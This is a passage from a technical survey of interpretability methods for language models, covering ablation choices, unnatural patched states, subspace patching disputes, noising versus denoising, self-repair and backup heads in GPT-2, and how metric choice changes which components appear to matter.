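The losses are low partly because the method searches for constants that make them low. The size of the reduction is more informative. For the median component, a better constant removes two thirds of the loss under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation. For circuit discovery, the ranking of components matters more than the size of the losses. Zero ablation ranks components quite differently from matched prompts, while the two kinds of mean and the random prompt give rankings that are closer to the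 matched-prompt ranking, all by about the same amount.

Matched prompts do almost as well as the optimal constant, but someone has to write them, and for some tasks no suitable pairs exist. They may also leak information, because a prompt that shares most of its words with the original produces similar activations. Optimal ablation avoids both problems. But it keeps whatever is constant across the task, so a component with the same activation on every prompt scores zero, as it does under mean ablation. It also doesn't work with ACDC, because the best constant for one component depends on which others the researcher has ablated, and recomputing it for every candidate circuit would take too long.

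### States the model never produces

All of these methods can put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. In the invented example, the component's mean output is 10, a value it never outputs. Resampling uses an activation that occurred in some run, but the rest of the model is processing a different prompt, and the combination may never occur naturally.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric argument for why this is hard to avoid. If a layer has two neurons and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, one prompt might produce the point (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first prompt into the run on the second gives (1, 1). Each neuron's value occurs naturally, but the combination does not, because (1, 1) lies about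 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc.

The same thing happens with almost any shape, given enough patches. The exception is a rectangle (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) with sides parallel to the axes, because every value of one neuron can then occur with every value of the other. Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of intervention on real models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

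They don't conclude that such interventions are invalid. A divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, for instance because it lies in a direction that their weights multiply by zero. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the patch. Which label applies depends on the claim. A hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the model normally works, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

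Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show the pernicious case. It has three hidden units and classifies an input as A when their sum is positive. Class A inputs activate only the first or second unit, and class B inputs activate none. To turn a class B input into class A, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes. For one of the two class B inputs, the sum becomes 0.5 and the network classifies the input as A, but the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit. The intervention therefore produces the expected answer through a unit that real inputs never activate.

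### Can researchers detect the harmful cases?

Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, September 2026) tested several candidate methods by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal behaviour doesn't change. Switching them off after an intervention shows whether its success depended on them. The main tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

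In tests by Liu and Chen, measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not reliably separate genuine successes from those that relied on a planted pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the misleading successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change tip the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger change.

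Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen's test reruns the model while holding each later MLP neuron within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range, but Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check because the test is designed to detect that. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A refined version recovered some of the loss, but not on every model and task, and they describe this case as open.

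In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons in any model and task, and the rate was 0.0% for patches that replaced the whole activation. However, when the planted pathway kept every neuron within range, the same check detected at most 2.6% of the misleading successes, so it could easily have missed natural pathways of that kind. The experiments also patched one location at a time, whereas testing a circuit usually means ablating nearly everything outside it at once, which could push the model much further from its natural states.

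### The dispute over patching a subspace

Researchers first argued about hidden pathways when studying subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation. A concept may correspond to one direction in activation space rather than to a whole head or layer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find the direction whose replacement best produces the desired change in the output.

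*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden neurons to show how this can mislead. The network copies its input $x$ to the first and third neurons and leaves the second at 0. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it always equals $x$. Only the third neuron carries the signal, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always 0.

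An input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third neuron from the second input into the first changes the output to 5, as it should. Suppose we instead patch along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. The inputs differ along this direction because of the first neuron, and the patch splits that difference equally between the two neurons. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch also produces the correct output, although neither of the first two neurons normally carries the signal to the output.

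Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern on IOI in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching that direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. If the direction had carried the information, removing a part with no effect on the output should have made little difference.

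Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argued that such effects can still be meaningful and that well-supported cases could reveal latent causal structure in the model, according to the summary in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). The three-neuron example gives this view some support, because rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues point this out themselves, but they argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, which makes the distinction less arbitrary there.

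In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz proposed comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. Patching the whole activation involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction. Training a direction to have a larger effect tends to select such a part.

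Across six small models, DAS with its usual objective had a significantly larger effect than the whole patch at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole patch instead removed most of the excess. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output, usually by very little, even though the whole patch had no significant positive effect.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation doesn't settle the dispute. In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction and the whole activation both change the output to 5, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the illusion. Makelov and colleagues judged one direction in the residual stream faithful after further tests, even though it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole stream. A much larger effect from a direction is a good reason to investigate it, but doesn't establish that the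 direction is an illusion.

It is also unclear how often real models contain such pathways. On the pronoun task, when Liu and Chen planted pathways that drove neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes ran through them, so DAS exploits such pathways when they exist. They also ran DAS on unmodified models while barring it from the direction it normally learns and from the main direction in which activations vary. None of its 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B relied on out-of-range neurons, but 49 of 154 did in Qwen2.5-7B on the "is" or "are" task. Liu and Chen call these only candidates, since no one knows which mechanism the unmodified model uses.

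Circuit discovery is less prone to this problem because it usually replaces the whole output of a head or layer instead of searching for a direction to patch. It can still produce unnatural combinations of components.

### Mean ablation in weight-sparse models

Despite these concerns, researchers still use mean ablation to study circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other node at its mean activation. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark needed only 12 nodes and 9 edges.

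They average activations over the general training data, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts built on the task's own templates. This makes the test more demanding in one respect, because the circuit has to include whatever detects the open string. A string is open in every quotation-mark prompt, so an average over those prompts would preserve that information, but an average over Python code in general does not.

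Gao and colleagues consider their validation relatively rigorous because they ablated in both directions. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, and ablating the few nodes inside it severely damaged performance. Some of their best evidence involves no ablation. One circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. If that account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the signal and make the model use one closing bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability.

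They nevertheless acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. In this stricter test, published in 2022, the researcher states what each node in the circuit computes, then replaces the node's activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the statement is true. In the quotation-mark circuit, for example, one neuron supposedly detects that a string has opened, whichever mark opened it. Its activation on a single quotation mark should therefore work just as well in a run with a double one. Freezing the nodes outside the circuit can't test this claim, because it doesn't replace the neuron's own activation.

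Causal scrubbing also treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their experiments, noting that they are often impractical.

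## Choosing the direction: noising and denoising

After choosing the prompts and the replacement value, a researcher must decide which run to patch. Noising corrupts part of a clean run, so it tests whether the model needs a component when the rest is intact. Denoising restores part of a corrupted run, so it tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour when the rest is corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these as tests of necessity and sufficiency, and neither result implies the other. They consider the difference underrated because the two directions seem symmetric but often lead to different components.

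### Two directions and three gates

Suppose components A and B feed directly into the output, and let 1 stand for a clean activation and 0 for a corrupted one. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a sum adds the inputs.

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
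| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row, where both inputs are clean, and changes one of them to 0. The AND gate's output falls from 1 to 0 whichever input changes, so noising finds both inputs. The OR gate's output stays at 1 because the other input is still clean, so noising finds neither.

Denoising starts with both inputs at 0 and changes one of them to 1. The AND gate's output stays at 0, but the OR gate's rises to 1, so denoising finds both inputs of the OR gate and misses those of the AND gate. The sum changes by 1 whether an input is noised or denoised, so both methods find its inputs.

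The invented "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit contains an AND gate because its neuron needs both "Peace" and the "Nobel" that the attention head copies. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that if the corrupted prompt replaces both words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head supplies "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" corrupted. Restoring the neuron is enough because its stored activation comes from a run in which both words were present.

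Denoising can also succeed by restoring only a cross-section of the circuit, while noising requires the whole circuit to stay clean. To bring "Prize" back in a corrupted run, a researcher needs to restore only two connections, the one from "Nobel" into the head and the one from "Peace" into the neuron, because the head then passes its signal to the neuron. To keep "Prize" in a clean run while corrupting everything else, the researcher must also leave the connection from the head to the neuron clean.

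### Which edges a search keeps

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of analysis to automated circuit discovery, where most methods use noising. A noising search may keep only one of an OR gate's two inputs, A and B. ACDC, which prunes edges one at a time, might first corrupt the edge from A. The output doesn't change, so ACDC removes that edge and leaves it corrupted. It then corrupts the edge from B, the output falls, and ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A.

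Methods that learn which edges to keep by gradient descent also tend to keep only one input of an OR gate, because adding the second makes the circuit larger without improving faithfulness. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, misses both inputs. It scores every edge with all the others intact, so each input looks unimportant. Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions on a one-layer transformer they built to implement each gate.

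| Gate | Noising search keeps | Denoising search keeps | Smallest faithful set | Smallest complete set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all inputs | one or none | all inputs | any one input |
| OR | one or none | all inputs | any one input | all inputs |
| Sum | all inputs | all inputs | all inputs | all inputs |

A faithful circuit has to reproduce the behaviour by itself, so it needs every input of an AND gate but only one input of an OR gate. Chen and colleagues test completeness by removing the circuit from the model and checking that the behaviour disappears. Removing one input is enough to disable an AND gate, but an OR gate keeps working until all its inputs are removed. Searching for the smallest faithful circuit therefore favours leaving out an OR gate's backup inputs.

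The rule for complete sets applies to gates that feed the output directly. In a longer chain, removing the last few edges would disable everything before them, so a very small set could pass the removal test without explaining much about how the model performs the task.

### Combining the two directions

Since noising misses OR inputs and denoising misses AND inputs, Chen and colleagues run both and compare the resulting circuits to label each edge. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to sums, which they call ADDER gates. To find a single circuit, their version of ACDC adds an edge's effect in the clean run to its effect in the corrupted run and compares the total with the threshold.

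They checked the AND, OR and sum labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same node. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, and removing one OR edge did little. For sums, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one. The labels also made some sense given the known circuit. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, such as the S-inhibition and induction heads that feed a name mover, while OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

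These labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, many edges that belong to sums will appear only in that circuit and be mislabeled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the circuits at about the same size. But if two circuits have exactly the same number of edges, each must have the same number of edges that are missing from the other. Matching the sizes therefore partly determines how many AND and OR edges the method reports.

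The combined search gave more complete circuits on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammar task. At equal size, removing the circuit found by the combined search damaged performance more than removing the one found by noising alone, and the gap was largest for EAP. Chen and colleagues also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges that differed between pairs of circuits. For circuits of 1,000 edges, the combined search reduced the average difference by 20 to 24 edges with ACDC, 4 to 6 with EAP and 90 to 108 with EdgePruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. The reductions for ACDC and EAP are small for circuits of that size, and the figures don't show how many edges still differed.

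Faithfulness improved less. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, except with EAP, where they were clearly more faithful. Denoising alone did worse than either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show the combined circuits are superior, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical. In practice, the gates can help compare tasks. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to look for conflicts between the circuits of two tasks, because a list of shared components would also include ones that a task could do without.

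### Four ways to test a circuit

Researchers can also test a finished circuit in either direction, and they can patch either the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues set out the four combinations, which are listed in the first three columns of the table below. The other columns apply them to a proposed circuit that contains only component A, when the model actually uses an AND gate, an OR gate, or a chain in which A feeds B and B feeds the output.

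| Run | Patch | A good circuit should | AND gate, only A | OR gate, only A | Chain, only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | corrupt the circuit | destroy the behaviour | passes | fails | passes |
| Corrupted | restore the circuit | restore the behaviour | fails | passes | passes |
| Clean | corrupt everything else | preserve the behaviour | fails | passes | fails |
| Corrupted | restore everything else | leave the behaviour absent | passes | fails | fails |

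All three circuits are missing B, and none of the four tests detects the omission in all three. Most of the seven studies that Miller and colleagues compared corrupt everything outside the circuit in a clean run. A circuit with only half of an OR gate can pass that test, but adding the test in the last row would catch the omission.

The middle two tests both aim to leave the circuit clean and the rest corrupted, but they disagree about the chain because restoring a circuit also affects components outside it. When a researcher restores A in a corrupted run, the model still computes B from A's clean output. B then passes on the right value, so the behaviour returns even though B isn't in the circuit. Corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run fixes B at its corrupted value, so B can't pass on the right one.

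Restoring a late component can also make a circuit look sufficient when it leaves out most of the computation, because the component's clean activation already reflects the computation of earlier components. Corrupting everything outside the circuit therefore gives stronger support than restoring the circuit for the claim that the circuit performs the task by itself.

### Self-repair

Redundancy matters in practice because language models often partly recover from an ablation. In self-repair, later components offset some of the loss from ablating an earlier one. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit were an early example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect again in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.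 Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Self-repair occurs in more than one task and in models other than GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall on 1,209 prompts in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They compared each layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer, with the damage from ablating the layer. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than losing the direct effect alone would have, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers.

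McGrath and colleagues found two ways that later layers compensate for an ablated attention layer. A later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects restored about 70% of the lost logit.

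Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups might come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components and so favour networks that still work when this happens, but they did not test this.

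### Why denoising doesn't solve the problem

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but the comparison is not exact. If it were, denoising would find the backup heads. Zhang and Nanda denoised one head at a time on IOI, with the logit difference as their metric, and found all three name movers but none of the backups.

A likely reason is that the backups are mostly inactive in the clean run because the name movers are working, so denoising a backup inserts a clean activation that contributes little. Unlike A and B in the OR gate above, which both carry the signal on the clean prompt, a backup produces most of its signal only when the name movers fail.

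Noising and denoising both understate the direct effect of a component that later layers suppress. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to the correct logit and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Corrupting the attention layer removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Restoring the attention layer in a corrupted run brings both back, so the logit rises by only 0.3.

Self-repair is usually incomplete, which limits the harm to circuit discovery. If later components compensate for 70% of a head's effect, the remaining 30% may still be large enough to detect.

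### Does self-repair have one mechanism?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined individual attention heads on ordinary text instead of a single task. They measured self-repair as a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, particularly in later layers. It was imperfect, and the amount varied greatly between tokens for the same head, with the model doing better without the head on some tokens.

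Rushing and Nanda identified two contributors to self-repair. One is LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model converts it to logits. A head's output often points the same way as the rest of the stream, so ablating the head makes the stream smaller. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what the other components contributed. This made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as only a rough indication.

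LayerNorm's contribution also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, resampling the head's output made the residual stream smaller on 91% of the tokens examined, compared with 99% for mean ablation and 100% for zero ablation.

The other contributor is a small number of MLP neurons that normally subtract from the head's output and subtract less when the head is ablated. For one head in Llama-7B, at least one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons compensated varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens.

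Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism. They are only moderately worried about its effect on circuit discovery, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Components near the threshold are more vulnerable, since a search may keep the wrong head if later layers compensate for one much more than for another.

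Rushing and Nanda also question whether backup name movers are a distinct kind of head. On more general text, these heads sometimes move names without any ablation. They also started moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda speculate that both kinds of head may respond to the same signal, which the earlier heads usually remove, but they list evidence against the broader theory behind this idea.

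### Ablating twice to find backups

If backups become important only after other heads fail, a search can ablate those heads first. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, measures the effect of ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a primary set chosen by the researcher. The score is the increase between the two:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ after removing } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ in the intact model})$$

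Here $u$ is the candidate, $S$ is the primary set, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much ablating $u$ changes the model's output. In the OR gate, ablating A has no effect while B is present and an effect of 1 once B is gone, so A scores 1. In the sum, A has the same effect either way, so it scores 0. In the AND gate, A matters only while B is present, so it scores −1. An irrelevant component also scores 0.

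To test the method, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. They evaluated the ranking with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | AUC for the eight documented backups |
|---|---|
| Ablating one head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
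| Best score using only the model without name movers | 0.767 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The ranking depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads, matched for depth and for the damage their removal caused, the AUC fell to 0.40 on average. Despite the high AUC, the top of the ranking can still contain errors, because only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.557, still far better than the 0.098 of the strongest intact-model method.

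Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads that took over. A method that also removes the name movers has an advantage in recovering their list, so tests that don't depend on the list are stronger evidence. In one such test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight highest-ranked heads at their intact-model outputs so that these heads couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. This is good evidence that the selected heads do some of the compensating.

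Evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the scores correlated positively with a separate measure of repair, but the average correlation was only 0.123. A researcher must also know which primary set to remove, so the method can extend a circuit but not find one from scratch.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation. In this account, later components already counteract the earlier component in the intact model, and ablating it releases them rather than switching them on.

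To test this, they vary the size of the intervention. They use pairs of true and false statements that differ only in the fact asserted, and ask four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, account for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They set a core neuron to a value $v$ and express the intervention as a dose:

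$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. Suppose the neuron outputs 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so $m$ is 5 and $\Delta$ is −6. Leaving the neuron at 8 gives a dose of +1, the midpoint gives 0, and the partner's value of 2 gives −1. Zero ablation gives −1.67, which goes beyond a full swap. For another pair with activations of 5.5 and 4.5, zero ablation gives −10, so the same ablation can be a very different intervention on different prompts.

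At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measure how much a later neuron or other small component contributes to the correct verdict. They find that within the range from −1 to +1, the contribution follows a nearly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ shows how component $r$ responds to the core, and $\text{own}_r$ is its contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. One late neuron in Gemma-2-9B has a slope of −0.727. On true statements, its fitted line runs from −1.06 in the intact model, where the neuron opposes the correct verdict, to +0.40 after a full swap, where the core gives the wrong signal and the neuron supports the correct verdict.

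Of the 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, partly because the directions were chosen for their clear connection to words for truth or falsity. Ahmad and colleagues then changed the task to IOI in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127. Two heads, both backup name movers, showed no measurable response.

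### How much does the dose account explain?

The experiments give good evidence that these components respond gradually instead of switching on at a threshold, but weaker evidence that the response is linear. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of −1, 0 and +1, then used them to predict the responses at −0.5 and +0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But a quadratic curve reduced the prediction error (chi-squared) about sixfold, and joining the neighbouring measurements reduced it about fourfold. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows the response is smooth but does not favour a line over other smooth curves. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

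A trained model's weights don't change during an experiment, so its response to any ablation is already determined, and in that sense compensation is present before ablation. The stronger claim is that the component opposes the core in the intact model. The Gemma neuron does this, as do the neurons in Rushing and Nanda's work that subtract from a head's output.

The evidence for active opposition is less clear for backup name movers. A negative slope means only that a head helps more as the name movers help less. Gong and colleagues found that the documented backups, taken together, already contributed positively to the right answer in the intact model. They measured only direct contributions, while Ahmad and colleagues included effects through later components, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, a head that helps a little in the intact model and more when the name movers help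 less fits the ordinary idea of a backup at least as well as that of a counterweight.

The IOI results also depend somewhat on the analysis. Without the measurement from the intact model, two of the later heads no longer pass the test for a reliable slope, and one head that the intervention shouldn't be able to affect starts to pass. With a different reference convention, all ten later heads pass. Ahmad and colleagues say their qualitative conclusions hold under both conventions.

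Ahmad and colleagues' account doesn't overturn the earlier finding that self-repair has several causes. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to the final normalisation step, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30%, but the two studies used different interventions. Ahmad and colleagues swapped one or two neurons between closely matched prompts, which may barely change the size of the residual stream, while Rushing and Nanda replaced whole heads with activations from unrelated text. On IOI, Gong and colleagues prevented LayerNorm from adjusting and found that the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, which suggests that normalisation plays some role there too.

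Uncontrolled doses could explain part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed, since a random replacement may barely disturb a head on one token and reverse its signal on another. But the evidence for the dose account so far comes from two narrow tasks, true-or-false verdicts and IOI. That is not enough to establish that it also explains Rushing and Nanda's results, which cover many heads on general text.

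The dose calculation is useful even without a single explanation, because it shows how evenly an ablation treats different prompts. On IOI, mean ablation gives both name movers a median dose of about 0, as intended. But the dose falls outside −1 to +1 for 8% of prompt pairs at head 9.9 and 40% at head 9.6. Comparing the two heads under mean ablation would therefore partly reflect how strongly the method disturbed each one.

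## Choosing the metric: logit difference, probability and KL divergence

A metric reduces all the logits of a patched model to one number, and different reductions can give opposite verdicts on the same component.

### What each metric measures

In the formulas below, $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, $r$ is the right answer and $w$ is the chosen wrong answer. Logarithms are natural, so KL divergence is in nats.

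| Metric | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $z_r - z_w$ | all other tokens, and any change that the two answers share |
| Probability | $P(r) = e^{z_r} / \sum_t e^{z_t}$ | how the remaining probability divides among the other tokens |
| Log probability | $\log P(r) = z_r - \log \sum_t e^{z_t}$ | the same |
| Rank | 1 + the number of tokens with a higher logit than $r$ | the size of every gap between logits |
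| Accuracy | the share of prompts on which $r$ has rank 1 | everything except which token comes first |
| KL divergence | $\sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$ | which answer is right |

The difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals their logit difference, because the sum over all tokens cancels. In denoising, Zhang and Nanda score a patch by how much it reduces the KL divergence from the clean output.

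Some tasks don't fit these definitions well. When an answer takes several tokens, as some country names do, the logit difference in *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses only the first token. Greater-Than has many right answers, so Zhang and Nanda add up the logits of all later years and subtract those of all earlier ones. With this metric, a change shared by every year no longer cancels out. For a war that began in 1732, there are 67 later two-digit endings and 32 earlier ones, so a head that adds 1 to every year's logit raises the score by 35.

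### A head that promotes both names

Suppose that on an IOI prompt "Mary" has a logit of 5 and "John" a logit of 2. All other tokens together have as much probability as "Mary", but each has only a small share. A head then adds 1 to the logits of both names.

| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Log probability of "Mary" | −0.72 | −0.35 |
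| Rank of "Mary" | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0 | 0.12 |

Logit difference measures no effect from this head, which is right for studying how the model chooses between the two names. But the head matters a great deal to why the model says "Mary" at all, and probability or log probability shows this. KL divergence suits a researcher who wants a circuit to reproduce the model's whole output. The KL divergence of 0.12 shows that the output changed, but not whether the change helped.

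Logit difference can also be misleading. The model usually favours the wrong answer in a corrupted run, so a patch that simply damages the model can look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive. For example, suppose "Mary" has a logit of 2 and "John" has a logit of 5 in the corrupted run, with the other tokens as before. A destructive patch lowers both logits to 1. The logit difference rises from −3 to 0, halfway back to a clean value of 3, while the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.024 to 0.018. Checking the two logits separately reveals the problem, because both have fallen.

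### Why probability can miss harmful heads

A probability can't go below zero, which limits how harmful a component can appear in denoising. When Zhang and Nanda replaced S2 with IO, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.03 on average, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The mean effect across heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a harmful head had to score below −0.027 to count as detected. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, so it went undetected even though it removed nearly three quarters of the remaining probability.

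When Zhang and Nanda added noise to S2, the answer still had a probability of 0.13. That left enough room for a further drop that both negative name movers were detectable using probability. When they instead replaced all three names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detectable with that metric. Both were still detectable using logit difference, which has no lower bound.

This floor is mainly a problem for denoising. In noising, the answer starts with a probability of about one half, so corrupting a harmful head can raise that probability substantially.

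Zhang and Nanda's lists also differ by metric on other tasks. The table shows how many components they detected with token replacement. For docstring completion, they counted a head separately at each token position.

| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, S2 replaced | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| IOI, S1 and IO replaced | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Greater-Than | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Docstring | 7 | 2 | 3 |

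Nobody has a complete list of the heads that should appear, so a longer list isn't necessarily better. But in the second row, the two heads that KL divergence missed are the negative name movers, which are known to matter. So KL divergence doesn't reliably find harmful heads either, at least when a researcher patches them one at a time. On Greater-Than, logit difference and KL divergence agree on four heads. Logit difference also identifies head 10.4 as helpful, and KL divergence also identifies head 10.7 as harmful.

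### Sharp metrics and saturation

Components add to the logits, and probability depends exponentially on the logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Two heads that have the same effect on the logits can therefore get very different probability scores if the rest of the model was in a different state when each was patched.

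Ratios of probabilities can exaggerate effects even more. Zhang and Nanda tested a metric that Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan devised for arithmetic, which includes the change in the right answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 then counts as 99, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 counts as 4. With token replacement, the corrupted probability is usually tiny, and Zhang and Nanda found that this largely explained the metric's pronounced peak in GPT-J's MLP layers. Corrupting the input with noise instead left a larger probability to divide by, so the effect was much smaller.

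Accuracy and rank change only when one token overtakes another. Suppose restoring any one of three heads adds 1 to the logit difference. On a prompt where the logit difference starts at −2.5, the answer stays wrong whichever head is restored, so all three score zero on accuracy. On a prompt where it starts at −0.5, restoring any one of them makes the answer correct, so each gets the full score.

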